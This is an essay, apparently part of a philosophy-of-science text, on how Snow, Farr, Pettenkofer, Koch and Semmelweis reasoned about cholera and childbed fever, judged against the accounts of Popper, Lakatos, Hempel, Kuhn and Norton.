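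Snow also compared the same places before and after the Lambeth company moved. In twelve sub-districts with only Southwark water, deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In the sixteen supplied by both companies, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. Snow extended the analysis in *Cholera and the Water Supply* (1856). Two later critics accused him of conceptual mistakes in it, but Coleman (2020) argues in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* that they misread his data.

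### How the official inquiry answered Snow

The government's General Board of Health appointed a committee, including Farr, to study the epidemic of 1854. The *Report of the Committee for Scientific Inquiries* gave fifteen pages to atmospheric causes and ten to London's water. According to Eyler, the results from South London impressed the committee, which accepted that sewage in the water had contributed to the deaths. But it concluded that some unknown cause produced the poison from organic filth, in either air or water. On this view, Snow's evidence showed only that the poison could also form in foul water.

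Farr made a similar adjustment. He pointed out that foul water gives off vapour from taps, drains and cisterns, so a household with Southwark water would also breathe worse air indoors than its neighbours did. Snow had shown that the water mattered but not that people had to swallow it to catch cholera, so Farr's account explains the 525 deaths and the 94 about as well as Snow's does.

Most of Parkes's other objections were reasonable at the time. In 1832 men had tasted the evacuations of cholera patients without falling ill. Washerwomen who handled patients' clothes did not seem to suffer more than other people. No one had convincingly identified the poison, and a fungus that some Bristol doctors had announced in 1849 turned out not to be it. Parkes was less fair when he complained that Snow blamed water alone, since Snow had also described how people caught cholera from dirty hands and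 bedding.

Snow's best-known case, the outbreak around the Broad Street pump in Soho, convinced few of his colleagues. Pumps were so common in London that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre. *Report on the Outbreak of Cholera in the sub-districts of Berwick Street*, by the government inspectors Fraser, Hughes and Ludlow, examined how well the layout of the streets let air through. But Paneth (1998) reports that the parish's own inquiry strengthened Snow's case. The inquiry identified a five-month-old baby as the probable first victim and found decayed structures close to the cesspool of the baby's house.

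The most telling evidence about the pump was two deaths outside Soho. A widow in Hampstead, several miles away on high ground, liked the taste of the Broad Street water and had it brought to her. Her niece drank some on a visit and went home to Islington. Both women died of cholera, though there were no other cases near them. They had not breathed the air of Soho, and vapour from the bottled water seems an unlikely cause of their deaths.

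Two deaths are a small sample, but a larger test was possible. An army surgeon's report on the Indian epidemic of 1817 mentioned a gentleman in Calcutta who boiled all his household's drinking water and thought this had kept them healthy. Someone could have asked Southwark customers in 1854 whether they boiled their drinking water. Those who did would still have breathed the vapour from their cisterns, so they should have died as often as their neighbours if vapour was to blame, and much less often if swallowing the water was.

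### Pettenkofer drinks the bacteria

In 1883 and 1884 Robert Koch found a comma-shaped bacillus in the intestines of people killed by cholera in Egypt and India, and concluded that it was the cause. Pettenkofer accepted that the germ, which he called *x*, was necessary, but held that it caused cholera only in combination with *y*, a local and seasonal condition of the soil. He thought an epidemic needed porous, dirty ground where the water level had recently fallen, not just the spread of the germ from person to person.

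On 7 October 1892, as a cholera epidemic in Hamburg was ending, Pettenkofer, aged 73, swallowed a cubic centimetre of broth full of living bacilli. He had first taken bicarbonate of soda to neutralise his stomach acid, so that nobody could say the acid had killed the bacilli. He had diarrhoea for several days, and his stools contained large numbers of bacilli. His former pupil Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment ten days later, became more seriously ill and also recovered. Pettenkofer concluded that the bacillus could not produce real cholera without suitable local conditions.

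It was a brave experiment and better designed than the tastings of 1832. It refuted the claim that anyone who swallows the bacillus will become dangerously ill. But Koch did not need that claim, just as someone who blames falls for broken legs need not say that every fall breaks one. The two sides also had not agreed beforehand on what would count as cholera. Pettenkofer thought the two men just had upset stomachs, while Koch's supporters thought both had cholera, one of them mildly. The culture may also have been weak.

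Koch had a difficulty of his own. According to the rules that now bear his name, a microbe causes a disease only if three conditions hold:

- It is present in every case of the disease.
- It does not also turn up as a harmless guest in other people.
- Grown by itself and given to a healthy animal, it produces the disease.

The cholera bacillus met the first condition fairly well. Koch had great trouble meeting the third, since animals do not normally get cholera. By 1893 the bacillus had clearly failed the second, because doctors had found it in the stools of some people around Hamburg who felt well. By his own rule, Koch should have doubted that it caused cholera. Instead, he gave up the strict form of the rule and accepted that some people carry the bacillus without falling ill.

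Each man had therefore saved his theory from awkward evidence by making much the same assumption, that the germ needs something more before it makes a person ill. Pettenkofer placed this extra factor in the ground, and Koch placed it in the person. Both proposals are reasonable as they stand. Popper's rule about added assumptions and Lakatos's demand for new facts both direct attention to what one could check next.

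Doctors could now look for healthy carriers. If Koch was right, a traveller who felt well could bring cholera into a town, and a laboratory could identify him from a stool sample before anyone else fell ill. Failing to find living bacilli in such people, or finding that they never infected anybody, would have counted against Koch's theory.

Pettenkofer's soil theory was also testable, since he and others had measured groundwater levels for years. The 1892 cholera epidemic in Hamburg was a severe test. Neighbouring Altona shared Hamburg's soil, weather and river, and the border between them ran along ordinary streets. Hamburg piped its water unfiltered from the Elbe, while Altona drew its water farther downstream, where it contained Hamburg's sewage, but filtered it through sand. More than 8,000 people died in Hamburg and a few hundred in Altona. Hamburg had four to five times as many inhabitants,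 which does not explain most of the difference. If Pettenkofer's theory were true, the epidemic should not have stopped at the boundary between two water supplies.

His assumption was therefore no worse than Koch's when he made it, but later evidence went against it. He was also partly right, since many people who swallow the bacillus have mild symptoms or none, depending on the dose, their stomach acid and whether they have been exposed to it before. His own experiment is good evidence of this, but it does not show that the soil mattered.

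### What the successes were worth

Miasma theory interests philosophers because it challenges the common argument that a theory which keeps making successful predictions is probably at least roughly true, since otherwise its success would be a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out the standard reply, that history is full of successful theories that scientists later abandoned as false. Defenders of the argument answer that the successes came from the parts of those theories that were true.

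In *Against Selective Realism(s)* (2017), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues that this answer fails for the theory Farr held. Its successful predictions about where and when diseases would strike relied on claims about decay and its airborne products that later scientists rejected.

Her example is good, but there is a reply to it. Farr's law follows from the assumption that the poison comes from filth and is more concentrated lower down, which is roughly true of sewage in water. The claim that people breathe the poison in adds nothing to the prediction about height. But nobody could easily have seen this in 1852. Farr thought the vapour caused cholera, and only a comparison in which air and water varied separately could show otherwise. Telling people to believe the parts of a theory that produce its successes is little help if they can identify those parts only after the theory has been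 replaced.

*A case study in explanatory power* (Tulodziecki 2011) argues that Snow preferred his theory because it explained more, and that he was justified in doing so even though nobody could yet settle the matter by observing the agent. Two towns that Farr himself described in 1852 illustrate the point. Exeter lost about 345 people to cholera in 1832, when water-carriers supplied it from streams that received sewage, and 44 in 1849, after waterworks had opened on the river two miles above the town. Hull lost about 300 in 1832, when it drank spring water, and 1,178 in 1849, after switching to a tidal river that carried its own sewage. Snow could explain both changes by the change in water supply, whereas a believer in bad air would have needed a separate explanation for each town.

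Popper, Lakatos and Norton would judge these facts differently, and they disagree most about 1852. By Popper's logical criterion, both theories were scientific and Farr's was better corroborated. Lakatos would have had to call Farr's programme progressive, because it had produced a surprising law that then held in Liverpool, while Snow had mostly collected suggestive cases. Norton would ask how strongly the law supported bad air in particular, and it hardly did, since Snow's theory also implied that people on low ground would suffer most.

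Lakatos and the evidential view disagree when a theory predicts a new fact that its rival would also have predicted, had anyone worked it out. Lakatos credits whichever theory predicted the fact first, while on the evidential view the order makes no difference. The history of cholera favours the evidential view, because Farr's priority did not show whether people breathed the poison or drank it. Popper's demand for severe tests also supports this view, since he wanted predictions that the competing theory contradicts. Snow's comparison of neighbours was a severe test of water against the air of the street, but Farr's law was not a severe test of bad air against bad water.

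The three accounts largely agree about the case as it stood by 1855. Snow's theory had implied a gap in cholera deaths between neighbours that no one would otherwise have expected, and the committee explained the gap only afterwards. If Farr had then correctly predicted that people who slept beside their cisterns would die most often, Lakatos would have had to call the vapour theory progressive again, whereas Norton would first have asked whether those people also drank more of the water.

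Popper and Norton still disagree about what earlier results give anyone reason to expect. In December 1853 Farr had found that correcting for elevation left much of the mortality unexplained, and the figures from South London later impressed him. When cholera returned in 1866, he noticed early on that the deaths clustered among customers of the East London water company, and he pressed for an investigation. The company insisted that it no longer used an old reservoir at Old Ford, but investigators found that it had been illegally pumping water from there and that sewage had got in. Norton would say that the evidence of 1854 had given Farr good reason to suspect the water, while Popper would say that Farr had made a bold guess and tested it. Farr now believed that water was by far the most important carrier of cholera in a city like London, but his report on the epidemic still included a version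 of the elevation law.

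## Does refutation explain how childbed fever was understood?

In the 1840s, women at Vienna's large maternity hospital died of childbed fever far more often in one of its two clinics than in the other. Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian doctor, rejected half a dozen explanations before he found one that let him reduce the deaths. Popper's followers claim him as an example of progress by refutation. Other philosophers think that refuting wrong answers was only a first step, and that he also needed positive evidence for his own answer, an account of how the disease arose, and colleagues willing to listen.

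Childbed fever is an infection that follows childbirth, usually within days, and many of the women who caught it died. Semmelweis described his investigation of the disease in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861), which the philosopher K. Codell Carter later translated into English.

### Two clinics in one hospital

From October 1840 the first clinic trained only medical students, all of them men, and the second trained only midwives. The clinics took new patients on alternate days, except that the first had one extra day a week.

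| Year | First clinic: deaths / births | Rate | Second clinic: deaths / births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 / 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 / 2,442 | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 518 / 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 / 2,659 | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 274 / 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 / 2,739 | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 260 / 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 / 2,956 | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 241 / 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 / 3,241 | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8% |
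| 1847 (chlorine washing from mid-May) | 176 / 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 / 3,306 | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3% |

Semmelweis wrote that over the first six years the death rate in the first clinic was on average three times that in the second. His totals give rates of 9.9 and 3.9 per cent, a ratio of about 2.5. (He printed the second figure as 3.38, apparently by mistake.) The true gap was probably wider than in his totals, because in bad months the first clinic sent sick women to the general hospital, which included their deaths in its own figures.

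The day of the week decided which clinic a woman went to, so the two groups of patients should have been much alike. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call this almost a randomised trial. Assignment was not fully random, because the first clinic was notorious and some women manoeuvred to get into the second.

### The priest's bell

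Hempel (1966), in a passage reprinted as *Hempel's Inductivism*, made the case famous among philosophers as a simple illustration of how scientists test hypotheses. He went through the explanations that Semmelweis rejected:

- *Epidemic influences in the air.* These should have affected both clinics and the rest of the city. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital also died less often than the first clinic's other patients.
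- *Overcrowding.* The second clinic was the more crowded one.
- *Rough examination by the students.* Birth itself causes worse injuries, and the midwives examined women in much the same way. When the hospital halved the number of students, deaths fell briefly and then rose higher than ever.
- *Fear.* A priest bringing the last sacrament walked through five wards of the first clinic behind an attendant ringing a bell. Semmelweis persuaded him to come silently by another route, and the women went on dying.
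- *Lying on the back during delivery.* Women in the second clinic lay on their sides. Semmelweis copied this in the first clinic, with no effect.

Hempel presented the tests of the last two as modus tollens, since the deaths should have fallen if either explanation had been right.

The refutations were not equally strong. Eduard Lumpe, who had worked at the hospital, argued that an epidemic influence might cause harm only where the local air was also corrupted. On that view, the gap between the clinics was evidence of bad air in the first. This is Duhem's difficulty again, and more comparisons of the clinics would not have resolved it.

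Semmelweis seems to have understood this, as *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) shows from the tables in Semmelweis's book. One table gives the first clinic's lowest and highest recorded death rates for each calendar month. For January, these were 3.2 per cent in 1847 and 20.8 per cent in 1842. No season had consistently low or high death rates, so it was hard to blame the weather, even in combination with local conditions.

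Ten more tables, which two later editors left out as largely redundant, cover crowding in the first clinic over 76 months. The busiest month, January 1846, had 336 births and a death rate of 13.4 per cent, but the rate was higher in 24 quieter months. Scholl compares this reasoning to a rule the philosopher John Stuart Mill published in 1843: if one thing causes another, the two should usually rise and fall together. Hempel's account, in which a single fact rules out crowding, doesn't explain why Semmelweis did so much arithmetic. Scholl adds that Semmelweis apparently overlooked an exception to the rule. Crowding might do its full harm once it reaches a certain level, and the first clinic might always have been above that level.

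The hospital had also tried an experiment that bore on Lumpe's idea. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, visited Vienna in 1847 and published an account two years later. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) includes a translation. Wieger reported that the authorities had made the two clinics exchange wards before Semmelweis became assistant, and that the deaths continued in the first clinic after it moved. If the old rooms or their air had been the cause, the deaths should have shifted to the midwives' patients, who now occupied those rooms.

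The evidence against rough examination as the cause was the weakest. Lynøe and colleagues point out that the brief fall in deaths after the hospital halved the number of students did not really falsify the idea. Fewer students also meant fewer hands examining the women. Semmelweis was right that roughness was not the cause, but the fall in deaths suggested that the students had something to do with it.

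### A student's knife

None of the rejected explanations was nearly right, so Semmelweis could not have reached the answer by crossing items off the list.

In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. The veins and lymph vessels of Kolletschka's arm were inflamed, as were the membranes around his lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same changes in women who had died of childbed fever, and in their newborn babies. He concluded that it was the same disease, and that matter from corpses had caused it in the women too. The doctors and students of the first clinic examined women in labour after dissecting corpses, and their hands still smelled of the corpses after they had washed with soap. Student midwives had much less contact with corpses.

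Kolletschka's death gave Semmelweis a reason to suspect corpses rather than, say, the students' boots, before he had tested anything. It was therefore evidence as well as the source of a conjecture, though Popper would say that it does not matter where a conjecture comes from. The argument relied on the similarity between two sets of autopsies, and one could reasonably doubt whether that was enough. *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909) reports that a reviewer named Breisky objected that Semmelweis had not proved that childbed fever and pyaemia, the blood poisoning that follows infected wounds, were the same disease.

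In mid-May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients. That month 36 of 294 women died, or 12.2 per cent. From June to December 56 of 1,841 died, or 3.0 per cent. In 1848 the rate was 1.3 per cent, and in two months of that year nobody died.

Semmelweis found further support in the hospital's earlier death rates. Before 1823, when students learned anatomy from leather models, about 1 per cent of patients died. In 1823, after the hospital had started teaching with corpses, the rate rose above 7 per cent. It fell again in some later years, to 1.7 per cent in 1827 for example, so dissection alone does not account for every change.

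In Carter's translation, Semmelweis also wrote that the first clinic's death rate was below the second's in the last seven months of 1847. His own figures contradict this, since the second clinic lost only 1 per cent of its patients that year. A later passage in the translation also puts the first clinic's mortality below the second's. But in the German, which Scholl prints, Semmelweis wrote only that mortality came within the range that had also occurred in the second clinic, which was true.

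### After it, or because of it?

Hempel pointed out that the success of the washing did not prove that corpse matter causes childbed fever. The hypothesis implies that washing will reduce deaths, and it did, but a false hypothesis can also imply something true. Popper would have agreed. But Hempel thought that passing the test gave the hypothesis at least some support, while Popper accepted only that the hypothesis had survived.

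Some of Semmelweis's contemporaries doubted whether washing had reduced the deaths at all. Kadar and Croft translate an 1850 editorial from the *Gazette médicale de Paris*, whose writer accepted the figures but thought the fall might have had another cause. He said everyone knew the "capricious and singular fluctuations" of childbed fever. Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the first clinic, made the same objection.

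Their objection had some merit, because the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from about 1 to about 30 per cent, and from January to March 1847, before anyone used chlorine, it was already between 1 and 4 per cent. Lynøe and colleagues think that modern statistics would have made the objection hard to sustain. But the usual calculations treat each death as independent, and deaths from childbed fever came in clusters, so chance in a single month could affect dozens of women.

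A better answer is that the improvement lasted. The monthly rate stayed below 5 per cent for nineteen months, from June 1847 to the end of 1848. The gap between the clinics, which had lasted at least six years, also closed, whereas a fading epidemic should have lowered the rate in both.

Semmelweis's theory may also explain the three months of low mortality before the washing began. The hospital had recently cut the number of students. Semmelweis, who dissected more than most obstetricians, was out of his post that winter and returned on 20 March. In April and May about 17 per cent of the patients died. He later wrote that "only God knows" how many women had died early because of him.

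Scholl points out that even if the washing worked, this leaves open why. A trace of chlorine might cure the fever, in which case the washing would save lives even if corpse matter were harmless. Semmelweis had changed how people washed their hands, but he could only infer what the chlorine removed.

According to Scholl, the philosopher Peter Lipton thought that people infer a hidden cause by asking what would best explain the facts. Corpse matter on the hands of only one group would explain why the death rates differed. This seems a fair description of how Semmelweis persuaded himself. It also accounts for why he settled on corpse matter when many hypotheses imply that washing will help, which Hempel's scheme does not explain. Scholl objects that the corpse matter was not entirely hidden, because Semmelweis could smell it and used the smell to check whether the washing had worked.

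The idea that chlorine cures the fever is harder to defend, because midwives' patients did well without chlorine, as did the hospital's patients before 1823. The most natural explanation is that chlorine removed something harmful that the dissectors brought with them. This argument depends on all three comparisons (between clinics, between periods, and before and after the washing), and it reveals little about what the harmful thing was.

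In 1849 Semmelweis tried to show directly that matter on doctors' hands caused childbed fever. He put pus and other discharges into the wombs of nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed changes like those in women with the disease. Scholl thinks he wanted to establish the mechanism by which soiled hands led to a patient's death. Kadar and Croft think he wanted to answer the objection that one event following another does not prove that the first caused the second. A better experiment could have served both purposes. He changed his method along the way and, as far as anyone knows, used no untreated rabbits for comparison. His doses were also far larger than the traces on a doctor's fingers. The obstetrician Friedrich Scanzoni said that anyone could poison a rabbit so crudely.

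A second series of animal experiments the next summer gave ambiguous results. Wieger, who was convinced Semmelweis was right, had meanwhile tried to infect rabbits and failed. Semmelweis's ally, the physician Joseph Skoda, had said that if the animal experiments succeeded, the other investigations would matter less. They did not succeed well enough for that, and Semmelweis's case still depended mainly on the hospital's figures.

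### The bed where the rounds began

At first Semmelweis required handwashing with chlorine only on entering the labour room. Nobody could pick up corpse matter inside, so he thought soap was enough between patients.

In October 1847, a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where rounds always started. After touching her, the examiners washed with soap and went on to the others. Childbed fever spread even though they had cleaned the corpse matter from their hands, and eleven of the twelve women then in labour died.

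Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from living bodies, and not only from corpses, could cause childbed fever, and he ordered chlorine washing after any examination that might have soiled the hands. Popper's account fits this step best. Semmelweis met a case that the strict version of his theory ruled out, and he adopted a wider version that brought a new precaution and a new prediction. Although she has criticized Popper on dogmatism, Parusniková argued in 2023 that Popper's philosophy was the best guide to how Semmelweis worked. Lynøe and colleagues accept this for Semmelweis's methods, but not for what happened to him afterwards.

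Semmelweis's account of the episode is a little too neat. His table gives eleven deaths for the whole of October, so every one of them would have been due to this patient. Twelve women had already died in September, before she arrived. Perhaps the students had grown careless about washing, which would save the theory, but somebody should have checked that at the time.

In November Semmelweis widened the theory again. A woman was admitted with a decaying, discharging knee but healthy genitals, and nearly everyone in her room died. Since he saw no danger in the examiners' hands this time, he concluded that particles from the knee had filled the air and reached the other women's wombs. He had such patients isolated from then on. Isolation was sensible, but it did not test whether the air was responsible, because it would also have stopped pus from the knee from reaching other patients on dressings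 or bedding.

Semmelweis made his boldest claim later, in a lecture of May 1850, when he said that every case of childbed fever came from decaying animal matter. When some women fell ill although nobody seemed to have infected them, he said the matter had formed inside their bodies, as scraps of placenta or of the lining of the womb decayed before being expelled.

Kadar and Croft show that Semmelweis had already included self-infection in his 1850 lecture, so he did not invent it to answer the critics of his book. It could still have been an ad hoc rescue, since one can prepare an excuse in advance. By Popper's rule, that depends on what else anyone could check. A pathologist could open the womb of a woman who had supposedly infected herself and look for decaying remnants. If Semmelweis was willing to count a clean womb against his theory, the addition made the theory more testable. If he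 called a case self-infection only because he had found no other source, it was ad hoc. He insisted that there were no exceptions, so he must have been tempted to do the latter.

Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, finds a deeper difficulty with Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. Doctors at the time identified the disease by its symptoms and autopsy findings. Several disorders fitted that description, and they shared no single cause, so the claim was false. Semmelweis could make it true only by defining the disease by its cause. Under that definition, a woman who had the fever and the inflammation but no decaying matter in her blood would not have childbed fever.

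By redefining childbed fever, Semmelweis risked making his claim irrefutable, like the chemists who redefine lead to save their law. But others could test the consequences of his new definition. It grouped the women with their babies and with Kolletschka, a man with a cut finger, and implied that the same precautions would protect them all. Physicians later defined infectious diseases by their causes in much the same way.

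### Thirty causes

Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in 1849, listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever in 1855. They included emotional disturbance, mistakes in diet, chilling, the pressure of milk, poor ventilation and infection from corpses. Carter finds that most obstetricians took a similar view. They agreed that decaying matter could cause the disease and that chlorine helped to prevent such cases, but denied that decaying matter caused every case.

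In *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine*, Donald Gillies argues that Hempel's account cannot explain this reaction but Kuhn's ideas can, if a medical paradigm includes how doctors classify diseases. Carter's evidence fits this well. Someone who took childbed fever to be a set of symptoms would have found looking for its single cause as odd as looking for the single cause of headaches. Popper's account of refutation does not explain the reaction, because it concerns what people should do with an observation once they agree on what they have observed.

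Parusniková warns that Kuhn's view may end up endorsing dogmatism as the norm, and one event in Vienna supports her. Skoda proposed a commission to list births and deaths by month, along with the assistants and students who had served, to see whether more women fell ill when those men did more dissecting. That would have been a severe test. The faculty agreed but left Klein off the commission. He protested, and the ministry stopped the work. Klein may have acted from hurt pride, but this is better evidence of unwillingness to test than anything in the history of bloodletting.

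Most of the critics behaved better than that, and some had good arguments. Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. If she is right, it is not very surprising that his colleagues were slow to believe him.

Kadar and Croft dispute part of her case. They report her as holding that Semmelweis had twice before insisted, without success, that he had found the only cause. They reply that he never published a version of his theory limited to corpses. Hebra, the friend who first announced the discovery in December 1847, had mentioned sources other than corpses, and so had Wieger. Carter likewise dates the claim of a single universal cause to 1850. Kadar and Croft seem to be right about the publication history.

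Her general judgement is better supported. Semmelweis overstated his averages, inferred that the air had carried infection from one patient's knee, and treated crowding as a refuted cause when it was only a doubtful one. His book was also long and quarrelsome, and few people probably finished it. These faults don't undo the results of 1848, but they left his readers to separate a strong finding from several weaker ones with little help from him.

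In 1848 the Copenhagen professor Carl Levy objected that the figures might be chance fluctuation, and that the small amount of matter that sticks under a fingernail could not kill anyone. Semmelweis had an answer to the second objection. He believed that decaying matter sets off decay in any living tissue it touches, as a little yeast ferments a whole vat, but he had not shown this.

### What the 2025 study adds

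Lynøe and colleagues give several reasons for the rejection of Semmelweis's theory. It conflicted with the belief in miasma, and it implied that doctors had killed thousands of their patients and that midwives were safer. They also blame the evidence, because Hebra publicised the work in late 1847, when the theory covered only contamination from corpses and the death rate was still 3 per cent. A misprint in Semmelweis's book made the improvement look smaller. It gives 912 births for February 1847 instead of about 312, which lowers the death rate for the five months before hand-washing began from nearly 8 per cent to 5.6.

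The university's press release, *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands*, simplifies this. Its writer, Fanny Klingvall, reports that doctors rejected the findings "not because of weak evidence" but because the findings did not fit accepted thinking. The release also quotes the ethicist Niklas Juth, a co-author of the study, whose account is closer to the paper's. He says the resistance was mainly "eminence-based, rather than evidence-based", meaning that it came from people's standing, but adds that the publication of poor preliminary results provoked it.

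The part about preliminary results is doubtful. According to Kadar and Croft, Hebra did not print the 3 per cent figure. He compared two badly chosen averages, 18 per cent before the washing and 2.45 after, so his readers saw a larger fall than had occurred. Wieger printed the much better results of 1848 in April 1849, though Lynøe and colleagues believe they remained unpublished until 1861. The writer of the Paris editorial was responding to Wieger's article and was still not persuaded. The misprint comes from a book of 1861, and Klein's clinic kept copies of its own reports.

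Their emphasis on accepted thinking is more convincing, though that thinking is harder to separate from the evidence than the press release suggests, because it affected how much the figures seemed to prove. The Paris writer was relying on accepted thinking, not protecting Klein's reputation. He believed, as nearly everyone did, that epidemics of childbed fever come and go for no visible reason, and anyone who believes this will see a fall in deaths as weak evidence that whatever happened just before it was the cause.

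Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Semmelweis should have reported only that fewer women died when doctors washed their hands, without explaining why. They contrast him with the surgeon Joseph Lister, who some twenty years later sprayed antiseptic into the air above wounds. Lister's method fit the belief that bad air caused disease, didn't offend surgeons and won acceptance quickly.

This is reasonable advice about persuasion, but it would not have answered the Paris editorial, which questioned whether the washing had worked, not why. Semmelweis also needed a theory himself. His first rule was to wash at the door. He learned to wash between patients by asking what the woman with cancer had in common with a corpse, and he would have had no reason to ask that if he had kept to the black box.

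Scholars disagree about what happened after Semmelweis left Vienna in 1850. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant*, find that mortality stayed fairly low, which would suggest that his opponents kept up the washing and objected mainly to the theory. The statistical study *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* links a rise in deaths to the end of the washing. Lynøe and colleagues report a peak of 9.1 per cent in 1854, when chlorine was still in use, at least in principle. The peak supports Semmelweis if the students had stopped washing and counts against him if they were washing properly, but nobody seems to have recorded which they did.

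### The opponent's microscope

Braun's list of thirty causes included the possibility that the germs of microscopic parasites float through the air into the wounds left by childbirth. Semmelweis dismissed this idea along with the rest of the list, but it deserved more attention.

In 1862 Braun encouraged his new assistant, Carl Mayrhofer, to look for such organisms, offered to pay for the research and helped him get a better microscope. Mayrhofer found them in discharges from more than a hundred living and dead victims. He grew them in a solution of sugar and ammonia, filtered out the other products of decay and injected them into rabbits, which sickened and died. He sometimes found the same organisms in healthy women, though never before the fifth day after delivery. Carter argues that Mayrhofer probably got the idea that the disease must have one cause from Semmelweis. If so, the next advance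 combined Semmelweis's idea of a single cause with the suspicion of Braun, his chief opponent, that organisms were involved.

The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* calls the corpse particles "a pretty accurate placeholder" for bacteria. The description was accurate enough for the first clinic, where decaying matter usually carried the bacteria and chlorine destroyed both. But the bacteria made the matter dangerous, and they can spread without decay. The streptococci that caused many of these deaths can live in a healthy person's throat, so a midwife who had never been near a corpse or a festering wound could carry them to a patient on hands that passed Semmelweis's test of smell.
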